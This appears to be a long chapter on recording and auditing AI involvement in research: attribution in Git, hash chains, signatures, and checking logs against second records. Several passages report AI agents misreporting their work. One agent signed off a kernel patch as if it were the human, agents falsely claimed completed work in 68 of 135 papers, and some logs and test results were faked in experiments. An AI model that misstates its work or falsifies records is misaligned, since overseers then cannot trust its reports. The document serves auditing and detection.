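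Transcripts are long and have no fixed structure, so someone has to extract the decisions from them. Luthra and colleagues did this with two independent passes by language models, and used further models to check the results. Transcripts also don't cover what people do outside the conversation. The scientist could open figures and scripts in a browser, and this would appear in the transcript only if someone mentioned it in a message.

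For the 14 outliers, the three would compare as follows:

| Place | What it would save | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around the model | The request, any data sent with it, the proposal and the model settings | Anything M. Varga did without calling the model |
| Helper process | The command that removed the samples, with hashes of the files before and after | What happened inside the command, such as trying four exclusion rules |
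| Transcript | The proposal at 14:05, the acceptance at 14:06 and the words "a standard outlier rule" | Whether M. Varga looked at the samples in another program |

A team that can keep only one of these records should probably keep the transcript, because it is the most likely to show who proposed the exclusion and who agreed to it. The helper's log is better evidence of which file the published p-value came from.

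### Packaging the record for outsiders

An application may keep a complete record that never reaches a collaborator. Brueckner and colleagues gave 20 research tasks to their own system and two commercial ones, one of which was Anthropic's Claude Science. Claude Science's documentation describes a stored record of the software environment behind each output, but none of its 20 output folders contained one. Brueckner and colleagues didn't check whether the application had kept the record internally, but someone who received only the folder would not have it.

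In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) propose an AI Research Object, a package that accompanies a paper and documents how AI was used. It contains the model's name and version, the settings, the prompts and outputs, and a record of human edits that separates the AI's text from the authors' final choices. A one-page inspection card summarises the package for readers. The files follow RO-Crate, an existing format in which a machine-readable list describes each file and its relation to the others, so software can inspect the package too.

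Binkyte and colleagues demonstrate their package on a related-work section that a small open model from the LLaMA 3.1 family drafted from the researchers' own reading notes. To keep the unpublished manuscript confidential, they replaced the full prompts and responses with hashes. Nobody can read a prompt from its hash, but anyone who later obtains the prompt can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. The package does include the prompt template and the reading notes, so a reader knows roughly what the model received. For sensitive work, they suggest different levels of access, where a reviewer might get the settings and hashes and a trusted auditor might get the redacted logs. They haven't yet tested whether reviewers find such packages useful.

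The .science package, which *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) introduces, contains a whole research session that a colleague can open in the same application and continue in a separate copy. It deals with three ways in which a shared record can mislead:

- A plan can look like something the team did, so the package keeps plans separate from records of what ran.
- A check of one version of a file can seem to cover later versions, so each review remains attached to the version it examined.
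- A file left out for privacy can look like a file that never existed, so the package lists what the sender withheld.

The developers tested this on a dataset of five points, with a deliberate error in the first version of the results, which gave the average of the y-values as 8 instead of 7. A review caught the error and a second version corrected it. They then made a third version without asking for a review, and the package correctly showed it as unreviewed. It also kept the plan for a further statistical test without implying that anyone had run it. The export preserved all 138 record fields they compared.

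This result shows only that the package preserves what the application recorded, which may be incomplete. The session's records contained no explicit links from inputs to outputs. They linked the first output to the message with the data file attached, not to the earlier message with the instructions, so a recipient had to read the conversation to find out what the task was. The developers also put the same material into an ordinary, well-documented folder. Both the package and the folder contained evidence for all seven questions they had prepared, such as which version a review had covered. A team without special software can therefore keep quite good records if someone maintains the folder.

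### Where capture breaks down

Researchers can bypass all these systems simply by using AI in another window. Suppose M. Varga pastes the data into a chatbot in a browser, gets the idea there of excluding 14 samples, and types the exclusion into the script by hand. The project's wrapper and transcript would contain nothing about the chat. A helper that tracks files might detect the edit, but it would look like M. Varga's own idea. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that their workflow assumes a self-contained exchange with one AI system, while real use is often spread across several platforms. This is probably the largest gap, because much of the capture software is designed for agents, but in the Oxford University Press survey, far more researchers used chatbots on the open web than used agents.

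Mo warns that hosted models, which run on a provider's computers, can "change silently", so two entries with the same model name may refer to models that behave differently. Some services don't name the model at all. When Brueckner and colleagues tested the commercial platform Biomni Lab, it displayed no version number, and the setting they used didn't reveal which model was answering. They also didn't record the version of Claude Science or of their own software. Besides the version and date, Mo recommends recording the address of the service, and asks providers to keep stable versions available. Even then, repeating a request may give a different answer. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) lists random sampling, variation in outside services and changes in the underlying infrastructure among the causes. A saved response is therefore often the only evidence of what the model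 produced.

Many models also generate reasoning text before they answer, and some providers return only a summary of it, or none of it. If the assistant had considered all four exclusion rules in hidden reasoning and proposed only one, neither a wrapper nor a transcript would contain the other three. Luthra and colleagues note that they infer self-correction by agents in their transcripts from visible messages and actions, not from internal reasoning. The full reasoning text would help, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

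The last gap would remain even if the software captured every call. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, observes that a record showing that step B followed step A doesn't explain why anyone chose B over C. When a model influenced the choice, Alnasir would also record the model's version, its input at that point, and the rule or threshold that turned its output into a choice. In the printing example, the rule might be to take the setting with the highest score. An engineer could then use the record to check whether the agent had followed that rule.

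The current PROV-AGENT software also doesn't record who is responsible for an agent's work; it stores only the agent's name and identifier. Its data model can link people or organisations to a whole campaign, the broadest unit of work. But a campaign may include thousands of decisions, and the person who started it may not have seen most of them. Mo proposes tagging each action with its phase of research and specifying which person is responsible for verifying each AI contribution. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite similarly record who accepted each piece of work.

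People can't write a reason for every captured event, and they don't need to. Kalinin and colleagues describe a microscope session with 671 recorded events, which form 215 cycles of observing, intervening and observing again, all under one unchanged policy. One written reason for that policy would cover the whole session. Kalinin and colleagues suggest that software log the routine steps and people explain only the consequential choices, such as why they selected a region or stopped an experiment. Under this approach, M. Varga would have needed to write only one sentence, explaining why those 14 samples should be removed.

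## Linking code and text to the AI session that produced them

A saved transcript is useful only if readers can find the relevant part. After a year of work, a team may have hundreds of AI sessions and one analysis script, and a reader who doubts line 30 of that script needs to know which session produced it. For code, the natural place to record this link is the version history, since most teams already keep one.

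### What Git records

In Git, the most widely used version-control system, each saved state is called a commit. It contains a snapshot of the project's files, a message, the identifier of the previous commit, and the names of an author and a committer, each with a time. The author wrote the change and the committer added it to the project. They may be different people, for example when a maintainer applies a patch (a proposed change) that a contributor emailed. Git takes both names from settings on the user's computer and doesn't check them. The blame command shows which commit last changed each line of a file.

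Git has no field for who thought of a change, so the exclusion of the 14 samples appears under M. Varga's name alone. Git also doesn't keep uncommitted alternatives, so the assistant's three rejected exclusion rules would be in the history only if someone had committed the script after each attempt.

A team can add the missing information to the commit message, to a separate record that covers particular lines, or to a session log stored with the code.

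### A line in the commit message

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has tried the simplest method on a very large scale. From early 2026, Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asked contributors who had used AI to add a line like this to the commit message:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The first item is the AI tool with its model version, and the other two are conventional code analysis programs. In a message to the developers' mailing list, Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find the commits made with a model's help if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if it turned out to be prone to certain security flaws. Corbet wouldn't guess whether either use would ever matter. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, objected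 that the line gave software companies free advertising and shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM". The Linux kernel documentation adopted this shorter form, which serves neither purpose because it doesn't identify the model.

On 8 October 2026, the kernel's maintainers agreed to drop the line, as LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports. A patch removing it from the documentation followed the next day, but Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described the removal as a proposal on 16 October. Kernel rules still require a human to review AI-generated code, sign off on it and take responsibility for it.

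The main reason was that most people ignored the requirement. LinuxStans reports that the news site LWN found the line in 1,884 of 18,533 changes for version 7.3, about 10%. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. According to Corbet, at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before applying patches.

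At that level of compliance, a missing "Assisted-by" line is very weak evidence that AI wasn't involved. Suppose AI helped with half of all changes and every such line was truthful. Of every 100 changes, 10 would have the line and 90 would not, and AI would have helped with 40 of those 90. A missing line would therefore lower a reader's estimate of the probability that AI helped only from 50% to 44%.

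Software could improve compliance somewhat. Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents* describes a test of two coding agents. With no instructions in the project folder, one agent signed off on the patch as if it were the human and used its own form of attribution, while the other added no attribution. Once the folder contained a file pointing to the kernel's rules, both agents followed them. Such a file wouldn't help with code that someone copies from a chatbot by hand.

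The Linux kernel developer Laurent Pinchart wanted to keep some form of required disclosure, arguing that people would know from a rule what the project expects, even if some of them broke it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that he expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. This is reasonable for an operating system, where reviewers can judge a patch largely by reading and testing the code. It is less convincing for research, because testing M. Varga's script would confirm that it drops 14 samples but would not reveal that an assistant had chosen them after seeing the first p-value.

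The maintainers suggested that contributors use the cover letter, an email that introduces a series of patches, to explain how they made a patch. The cover letter has more room for detail, but it normally stays in the mailing-list archive and out of the Git history. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, had proposed a format that would suit research better, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". Readers who see "design" at least know that the AI may have supplied an idea as well as code.

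Xen Project's *[DISCUSSION] AI-assisted patch attribution guidance* (2026) proposes making the line optional. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) notes that NetBSD bans AI-generated code, while Mesa requires people to understand any generated code they submit.

### Line-level records under Agent Trace

A commit message covers the whole commit, which may mix lines from a person with lines from several AI sessions. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (January 2026), a draft specification from a company that makes an AI code editor, attributes ranges of lines instead. Cognition, which also makes coding agents, lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the specification's supporters in its post *Agent Trace* (2026).

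Suppose that the assistant wrote a 40-line block for cleaning the data, including the exclusion. A record of it might look like this:

```
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7c1e4b7a-3f52-4d0e-9b61-2a8f0c5d9e14",
  "timestamp": "2026-05-12T14:07:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "a41f09c..." },
  "files": [{
    "path": "clean.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(link to the saved conversation)",
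      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "provider/assistant-a-4.1"
      },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 11,
        "end_line": 50,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5d20c7e1"
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The "vcs" field identifies the version-control system and the commit. The "files" field links lines 11 to 50 of clean.py to the conversation and model that produced them. The contributor type can be "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". The content hash lets software recognise those 40 lines if they move.

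To find where a line came from, a reader runs blame to get the commit that last changed it, opens that commit's trace and looks for a range that includes the line. The trace uses line numbers from the time of the commit, so the software has to convert the current line number to the earlier one. For example, if someone has since added five lines at the top of the file, today's line 30 was line 25.

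A valid record needs only a version, an identifier, a time and at least one file with a range of lines. It can leave out the model, the conversation and even the commit, but without the commit, nobody can tell which version of the file the line numbers refer to. Cursor's own examples also give the version as "0.1.0", while the draft's formal schema accepts only versions made up of two numbers, so a strict checker would reject the examples.

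The link to the conversation is the most valuable field, because it leads to the transcript. Cognition argues that a link also keeps long conversations and personal information out of the trace. But the conversation may be on a company's server, and if the company deletes it or the researcher closes the account, the link in the trace will no longer lead to the transcript.

Cursor says Agent Trace is not meant to establish who owns the code or its copyright, track which training data influenced the model, judge whether a contribution is good, or require any particular interface. It also lets each tool decide how to store traces. A trace can't go inside the commit it describes, because Git computes a commit's identifier from the commit's contents, and adding the identifier to those contents would change it. Teams have to keep traces in a later commit, in Git notes or in a database.

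The format has no obvious way to record deletions, although the specification counts them as contributions. If an assistant removes a check that would have stopped the script when samples were missing, there are no lines left for a line range to cover.

### Session logs in a nuclear software project

In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) stored the session logs themselves with the change. They work at Idaho National Laboratory on TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through materials. The team develops it under NQA-1, a nuclear industry quality assurance standard that requires documented procedures, traceable changes and independent verification.

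The team used AI agents to build two new validation cases, which compare the program's results with published experiments. Before starting, the agent had to ask for the number of an issue, an entry in the project's task list that describes the purpose and design of a change. Each commit message had to include a reference to that issue and how much the AI had contributed. The team also saved the agent's session logs and linked them to the commits. A reader could then trace a line of code to its commit, and from there to the reason for the change and the agent session that produced it.

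The second case concerned the release of deuterium from tungsten with a thin oxide layer, where no published model reproduced the experimental data. The agent recommended treating the oxide as a separate region. This proved more complicated than necessary, so the team switched to a continuous description. The work took about 70 commits. The final code contains only the chosen approach, but a full log can record which alternatives the agent offered and who rejected them.

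Bhave and colleagues also had AI write readable summaries of the logs, and found that these abbreviated or obscured how the agent had made its decisions. As a hypothetical example, the summary "modelled the oxide as a continuous layer" could be accurate but leave out the agent's original recommendation. The team suggests instructing agents to preserve critical decisions and important prompts. That may help, and newer models may write better summaries, but it is safer to keep the full log and treat the summary as a guide to it.

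Full logs take up a lot of space, so the team proposes keeping recent ones intact and compressing or simplifying older ones. Reversible compression loses nothing. Simplifying is riskier because someone may question a result years after publication, when only the simplified log is left.

The agents sometimes overlooked written instructions during long sessions, so Bhave and colleagues recommend adding the log automatically with a pre-commit hook, a small program that Git runs before each commit. They also found that the record did not remove the need for checking. In the first case, the agent left a term out of an equation, repeating an ambiguity in the source paper, and it took human review and testing to find the mistake.

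Under their framework, the person directing the work is the author of the code, however much of it the agent wrote. NQA-1 requires someone other than the originator to verify a change. If the agent counted as the originator, the person who directed it might claim to be an independent reviewer. The rule prevents this, but the author's name in Git then identifies who is responsible for the code, not necessarily who wrote it, so the separate statement of AI involvement is essential.

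### How attribution decays

Attribution that is correct on the first day can become wrong as people and agents edit the code. Suppose the 40-line block goes through three commits, all made under M. Varga's name:

1. The assistant writes lines 11 to 50 of clean.py.
2. M. Varga rewrites lines 21 to 30 by hand.
3. A second agent moves the whole block to a new file, filters.py.

If everyone follows the rules, a reader who looks up the block after each commit finds the following:

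| Method | After the first commit | After the rewrite | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git blame alone | M. Varga changed all 40 lines | M. Varga changed all 40, in two commits | M. Varga changed all 40, in the latest commit |
| Line in the commit message | AI helped with 40 | AI helped with 30, with no mention of AI for 10 | AI helped with 40 |
| Agent Trace, using ordinary blame | The assistant wrote 40 | The assistant wrote 30, and 10 are human, mixed or missing from the traces | The second agent wrote 40 |
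| Session logs | The full first session | The first session, with the rewrite visible only in Git | The session about the move, from which the reader must work backwards |

After the 40-line block is moved, the "Assisted-by" line in the latest commit message attributes M. Varga's ten lines to AI. If M. Varga had moved the block by hand, that commit would have no "Assisted-by" line, and all 40 lines would appear to be written by a human.

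Agent Trace also gives the wrong answer, though a more precise one. Ordinary blame leads to the commit that moved the block, and that commit's trace links to a conversation in which someone asked the second agent to move some code, but the exclusion rule came from an earlier conversation.

The content hash is supposed to solve this problem, but the original hash covers all 40 lines, so it no longer matches once M. Varga has rewritten ten of them, even though the other 30 are unchanged. A tool could write a new trace after the rewrite, with separate hashes for lines 11–20, 21–30 and 31–50. All three would still match after the move, unless the second agent also renamed a variable. Blame's option to search for lines moved from other files would also lead back to the first two commits if the text were unaltered.

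The label "mixed" also loses information because it covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, whether the edit changed one character or nearly everything. Any figure for the share of a project's code that AI wrote, including those that companies publish, depends on how someone counted mixed lines.

Rewriting the commit history can break the links. Developers often combine several commits into one before adding them to the main project, which produces a new identifier, so a trace that refers to the old commits may point to nothing. Cursor leaves each tool to handle this. Emailed patches cause a similar problem. Blake (2026) withdrew a proposal for signed records of AI involvement in the Linux kernel after other developers pointed out that most signatures would become invalid when a maintainer applied the patch to a newer version of the code. A plain line in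 the commit message survives because it is sent with the patch.

A team could reasonably use all three methods. A line in the message warns readers, a trace lets them find the conversation, and the full log is a backup if the link fails. The log matters most because someone can use it to rebuild the attribution, even if doing so is slow.

### Prose

Writers rarely commit each paragraph to Git, but a text editor can save every keystroke, paste and AI suggestion. DraftMarks, a research tool for readers, uses this kind of history to mark up the finished text, with eraser crumbs where the writer revised heavily and masking tape over passages that AI generated. Readers can then see where the effort went, which a single percentage of AI-written text would not show.

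Even a complete archive of keystrokes is weak evidence of who contributed the ideas. If M. Varga writes a paragraph and asks a chatbot to rephrase it, the chatbot may produce every character of the final version without adding an idea. But if the chatbot proposes excluding outliers and Varga types "we excluded 14 outliers using a standard rule" into the methods section, the archive will show no AI-written characters in that sentence.

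## Protecting the record against alteration and omission

Whoever keeps transcripts, logs and commit histories can usually edit them. If a critic asks about the 14 outliers a year after publication, M. Varga could delete the log's mention of the three rejected exclusion rules in a few seconds. Hashes can make such an edit detectable, but only if someone other than M. Varga holds part of the evidence.

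### How a hash chain works

Software can also compute a hash, the short code that identifies a file's contents, for a single log entry. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash. With a modern method such as SHA-256, there is no practical way to construct a second text with the same hash. Nobody can calculate the text from its hash either, although someone can guess the text and check whether the hashes match.

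In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. The table shows three entries from the outlier record, with invented four-character hashes (SHA-256 hashes are usually written with 64 characters).

| Entry | Text | Previous entry's hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02: assistant opens the file of 412 samples | None | 7b1e |
| 2 | 14:05: assistant proposes dropping 14 samples after trying four exclusion rules | 7b1e | c940 |
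| 3 | 14:06: M. Varga accepts | c940 | 52fa |

Software computes an entry's own hash from everything else in its row. Suppose M. Varga changes "four exclusion rules" to "one exclusion rule" in entry 2, then tries to hide the change:

| What M. Varga has changed | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The text of entry 2 | Entry 2's own hash, which is still c940 but should now be e81d |
| Also entry 2's own hash | Entry 3's link, which is still c940 and no longer matches entry 2 |
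| Also the link in entry 3 | Entry 3's own hash, which is still 52fa but should now be 19d6 |
| Also entry 3's own hash | None |

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes software that controls what AI agents may do. The software's verifier checks a chain like this from the beginning and reports the first problem it finds, such as a missing entry number, a broken link or a wrong hash.

After the fourth change, the chain is valid again. Anyone who controls a whole chain can therefore alter an early entry and recompute everything after it. A script could do this for a million entries in seconds. Git has the same weakness, because its commits form a hash chain that M. Varga can rebuild on their own computer.

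Removing entries from the end of a chain is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026) notes of its own audit log that a chain is still valid after losing its last few entries. If M. Varga deletes entry 3, the acceptance at 14:06 is gone, but entries 1 and 2 still pass every check. The BioFirewall verifier can detect the deletion if someone has kept the latest hash and the number of entries elsewhere.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured these weaknesses on a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions, and the chain alone exposed the change at nine. It missed the change to the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. They also created ten forks, each splitting the log into two versions that someone could show to different readers. Each version was internally valid, so the chain exposed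 none of the forks, but comparing the versions with hashes published elsewhere exposed all ten.

### Signatures and outside timestamps

A digital signature is a code computed from a text with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that a holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If M. Varga signs the latest hash and a colleague then edits the log, the colleague can recompute the hashes but can't sign the new one without Varga's key. Varga, however, could edit the log, recompute the hashes and sign again.

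To rule this out, someone else has to hold the latest hash. Suppose the team sends 52fa to a journal on the evening of 12 May. M. Varga can still rewrite the chain, but the rewritten chain will end in a different hash from the one the journal received. The journal doesn't need to see any of the entries.

Methods for showing when a digital document existed are older than today's AI systems. *How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) takes as its model the laboratory notebook, in which scientists enter dated notes one after another and leave no pages blank. It proposes digital procedures that keep the documents private and don't require the timestamping service to keep any records. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that to show a document existed before a certain moment, its owner has to cause an event based on it that others can observe, such as the publication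 of its hash. To show that it was created after a certain moment, the owner has to include something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices.

A timestamp from 12 May would stop M. Varga from writing the whole record in September and backdating it. But M. Varga could still timestamp two versions on the same evening and later produce the more flattering one. Bindschaedler and colleagues deal with this by having each recorder announce in advance where it will publish its hashes. If two hashes appear for the same batch of entries, the earlier one counts, and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

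They publish their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain, so that parties in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They estimate that protecting 100,000 entries, with one hash for every 100, would cost $2.30 on a cheap network. They acknowledge that parties who already agree on an auditor may do better with an ordinary timestamping service. Most research teams probably don't need a blockchain, because they already deal with journals, funders and data repositories, any of which could hold a hash.

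In *ClawXiv*, a proposal for an archive of research by people and AI systems, Kornai (2026) argues that if a person made only minor corrections to an AI system's draft, their signature should count as approval, not authorship. Under a planned extension, the archive would preserve the AI's draft unchanged and store each human edit as a separately signed layer.

An approval also applies only to the version that the person approved. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim whose wording someone changes after its approval, while the evidence and the approval still refer to the old wording. Every document is genuine, but they no longer describe the same claim. If the approver signed the hash of the exact text, a reader can detect the change because the published text will have a different hash.

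### Unaltered, complete and true

A record is unaltered if nobody has changed it since it was written, complete if it contains every event it should, and true if its entries were correct when they were written. It can have any one of these properties without the others.

| Property | How the outlier record could fail | What cryptography can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | M. Varga later changes "four exclusion rules" to "one" | Expose the change, if someone else holds a hash |
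| Complete | The software never logs the three rejected rules | Expose entries removed after a hash left the team, but not entries that nobody wrote |
| True when written | M. Varga writes "checked against the instrument log" without opening it | Nothing |

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, note that financial auditors make a similar distinction between whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. A company's claim that its logs are "complete and tamper-proof" therefore needs two kinds of evidence. Signatures and hash chains can show that a log is tamper-evident, meaning that people can detect later changes, but nothing can show that it is tamper-proof. To test completeness, an auditor must compare the log, in both directions, with another record that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action must reach. For example,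 a research team could compare its log with the AI provider's list of calls. If the provider lists 40 calls and the log contains 37, three are missing from the log.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this kind of comparison on agent software, the program that runs an AI agent's tools and writes its log. They added a hash chain to one such program's logs and made the program write false ones. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 chains passed verification because the program had computed the hashes from the false entries. They also had a separate process record the traffic with the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Comparing this second record with the logs exposed all 28 false logs.

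They also found unintended omissions. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the program rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, 19 of 28 runs had logs that looked complete but lacked tool calls the model had made.

Comparing a log with a second record is a much better way to detect alterations than reading the log closely. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each and gave the altered and original logs to language models and people. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. People, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. In a later test on runs with a different model, comparison with the second record exposed 64 of 66 alterations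 and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

The second record can also contain false results. In one experiment, a program changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the record of the model's traffic also contained the false result. Dai and colleagues detected the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, because they had separately logged the test program's exit code. They could have rewritten the second record themselves, so they also retrieved the AI provider's copies of 708 model calls, all of which matched. But these coding tasks took at most seven minutes, while a research project can last for years. This kind of logging also would not record what M. Varga asks a chatbot in another window.

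Comparing records can show that an agent wrote a sentence, but the sentence may still be wrong. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine AI agents each tried to write 15 research papers, one per open problem, and 68 of the 135 submissions falsely claimed completed work. A perfect transcript would still contain those false claims. Similarly, if someone enters the wrong role for the AI in a ledger protected against later changes, such as CreditMap's, the ledger will preserve the error.

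### Five protections in one research project

Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, combined several protections in their own work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where language models helped to classify sources, criticise analyses and draft text. Their main case is a study of how provincial guidelines for science funding changed. Before the study's confirmatory stage, they fixed 21 measures of how the process was working and wrote down what each could not detect.

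They save every change in Git. At important points they freeze the project by listing the hash of every protocol document, source and script, so that a program can recompute the hashes and find any differences. After a freeze, they can make changes only by adding to a list of amendments, and they can't rewrite earlier entries.

Every piece of evidence has to link to a file with a matching hash, or to an outside source with a fixed version or date. M. Varga's p-value of 0.03, for example, would have to link to the saved output of the statistical test, not to a note where someone had copied the number.

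Before work moves on or files leave the project, they must pass an automatic check called a gate. The log keeps every attempt, including failures. A person may override the gate that looks for protected information and unsuitable wording, but must log the time, task, number of files, verdict, reason and the role of the person who released the files. Under the project's rules, an override without this entry is treated as if it never happened.

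Whoever produced a file may not approve it. Models from other companies review the work in a separate folder that contains only the files they need. A script inserts every reported number from its source and assembles the text, so another program can rebuild the document and compare it with the original byte for byte.

The table shows the main results and how much weight each can bear. A "gap" is a requirement that an attempt failed to meet.

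| Measure | Result | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to pass a gate | 24, of which 6 had at least one gap | The gates ran and recorded failures |
| Sentences that appear to make a claim and have a registered claim | 151 of 398 | How much of the manuscript the register covered |
| Registered claims with linked evidence | 167 of 167 | The team followed its registration procedure |
| Sampled claims with sufficient evidence | 10 of 30 | A judgment about the quality of the evidence, from a small sample |

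Zhou and Yu treat all these results as provisional and exploratory because the final freeze of their measurement system had not yet taken effect. They accept only the gate results as evidence of how well the mechanisms work, but a block doesn't necessarily mean the gate prevented a mistake. The gate for protected information and wording blocked all three of its runs, and the team recorded 234 of its hits as false alarms and none as real problems. The byte-for-byte comparison had no result because nobody had yet registered a version of the manuscript, so Zhou and Yu report it as undefined rather than as a perfect score.

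They also encountered the weakness at the end of a hash chain. In one candidate version of their system, someone could have altered a byte in the last entry and both audits would still have passed. They added a checkpoint after the last entry and a test that alters that byte to check that the audits now fail.

The protections had their clearest effect when the study's main test failed. The team had pre-registered the test, fixing both the procedure and the response to a failure before seeing the results. Software ran the test once, on data from years that the operators had never read, and the result was "No-Go". Following the study's stopping rule, the team halted the work, withdrew the claim that the test was meant to support and went back to revise its protocol. The hashes helped to show that the rule came before the result, though they couldn't have forced the team to follow it.

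Sealing the exclusion rule before the first test would also have helped M. Varga's team with the outliers. M. Varga could still have accepted a different rule at 14:06, but only by adding a timestamped amendment or visibly breaking the protocol.

This is still rather weak evidence that other teams should copy the whole system. Zhou and Yu designed it, ran the study, measured the results and settled disputes about them, and one role in the team both produced work and settled disputes. They had no control group because they couldn't repeat the study without the protections. A second, older project had only partial records. They don't claim that the system improved the research or saved time, and they didn't manage to measure its cost.

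### When every claim has evidence and the evidence is weak

The score of 167 out of 167 means that each registered claim had at least one piece of evidence attached. The audit of 30 claims found that the evidence was good enough for only 10. With such a small sample, the true share of claims with good enough evidence could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Zhou and Yu couldn't report how many of the other 20 the audit had marked as not applicable, so some of those may not have been failures. Even so, the perfect score alone would give a much too favourable impression. It also leaves out the 247 sentences that appeared to make a claim but had no registered claim.

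Suppose M. Varga's paper states that the team removed 14 measurement errors, and links this claim to a file listing the 14 samples and their values. The hash matches, and the file is the one the team used. The values are far from the average, but a reader would need the instrument log to tell whether they are errors. Software can confirm that the link works and the file is unaltered, but somebody has to read the file to notice that it doesn't support the claim.

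Checking numbers automatically raises a similar problem. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. For example, one paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

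Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker, which compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the result files. It also tries slightly different numbers to see whether they match just as well. Of the 85 claims it certified, 78 were traceable to the right result. But it certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. Failing this check is therefore a reason for someone to look at the number, not evidence of misconduct. Passing it shows where the number came from, but not whether the experiment was any good.

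Zhou and Yu had a similar problem while preparing a second review of their evidence. The material for the reviewers matched its frozen source in every automatic check, but it contained unfilled placeholders and gave file locations where the reviewers needed quotations, so nobody could have judged the claims from it. They withdrew the material and added a rule that someone with no knowledge of the project must first complete a judgment from a single page.

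### Keeping prompts private

A record detailed enough to check may contain patient data, unpublished ideas or a colleague's manuscript. Deleting the sensitive words from an entry would change its hash and break the chain. *aiAuthZ* describes software that builds the chain from hashes of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the team can later erase the content and the chain remains valid. The erasure becomes a new entry, so readers can see that content was removed.

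Replacing prompts and responses with hashes, as Binkyte and colleagues did partly to keep peer review anonymous, hides the text well if it is long and unpredictable. If the text is short or easy to guess, a reader can recover it by hashing guesses until one matches. For example, if a team publishes only the hash of each entry's disposition, a reader can hash "accepted", "revised", "rejected" and "deferred" and see which one matches. A date of birth is also easy to recover, because a century has only about 36,500 days and a computer can try them all in well under a second. Long text is vulnerable too if most of it is public. For instance, if everyone knows the prompt template and only a patient's name is secret, an attacker needs to guess only the name.

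Zhou and Yu left the hash of the file that lists their gate's search words out of their inventory, because outsiders could have used it to test guesses about what the team was trying to protect.

The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the text before computing the hash, and to keep both the value and the text secret. An attacker who guesses the word "accepted" still gets the wrong hash without the random value. When an auditor needs to check the entry, the team reveals both the text and the random value. Each entry needs its own value, because otherwise revealing one entry would make all the others easier to guess.

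Encryption lets a team keep the full text and show only parts of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each entry a separate key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those entries. But anyone with the key for a batch can derive the separate keys for its entries, so a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch. Their system also stores a hash of each entry's unencrypted content, so a short, predictable entry would still need a random value to prevent someone from guessing the content and checking it against the hash.

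These methods create a new risk, because the team may lose the text or the key, and a hash can't restore the text. During Zhou and Yu's study, someone ran two scripts only to see their help pages, but the scripts overwrote a key and left one sealed file permanently unreadable. Publishing everything carries the opposite risk, that private text can't be removed. Kornai warns that the archive can't guarantee deletion once many people have copied a file, so a patient's name in a public transcript may remain public permanently.

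A reader who has only hashes also can't judge whether the evidence supports a claim. The audit that found sufficient evidence for 10 of 30 claims would have been impossible with hashes alone. Someone outside the team therefore needs access to the readable record, even if the public doesn't. M. Varga's team could publish the latest hash, let the journal's statistician read the entries for 12 May, and replace any patient names with codes before the assistant sees the data.

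## The responsible person: sign-off, accountability and the rules that require them

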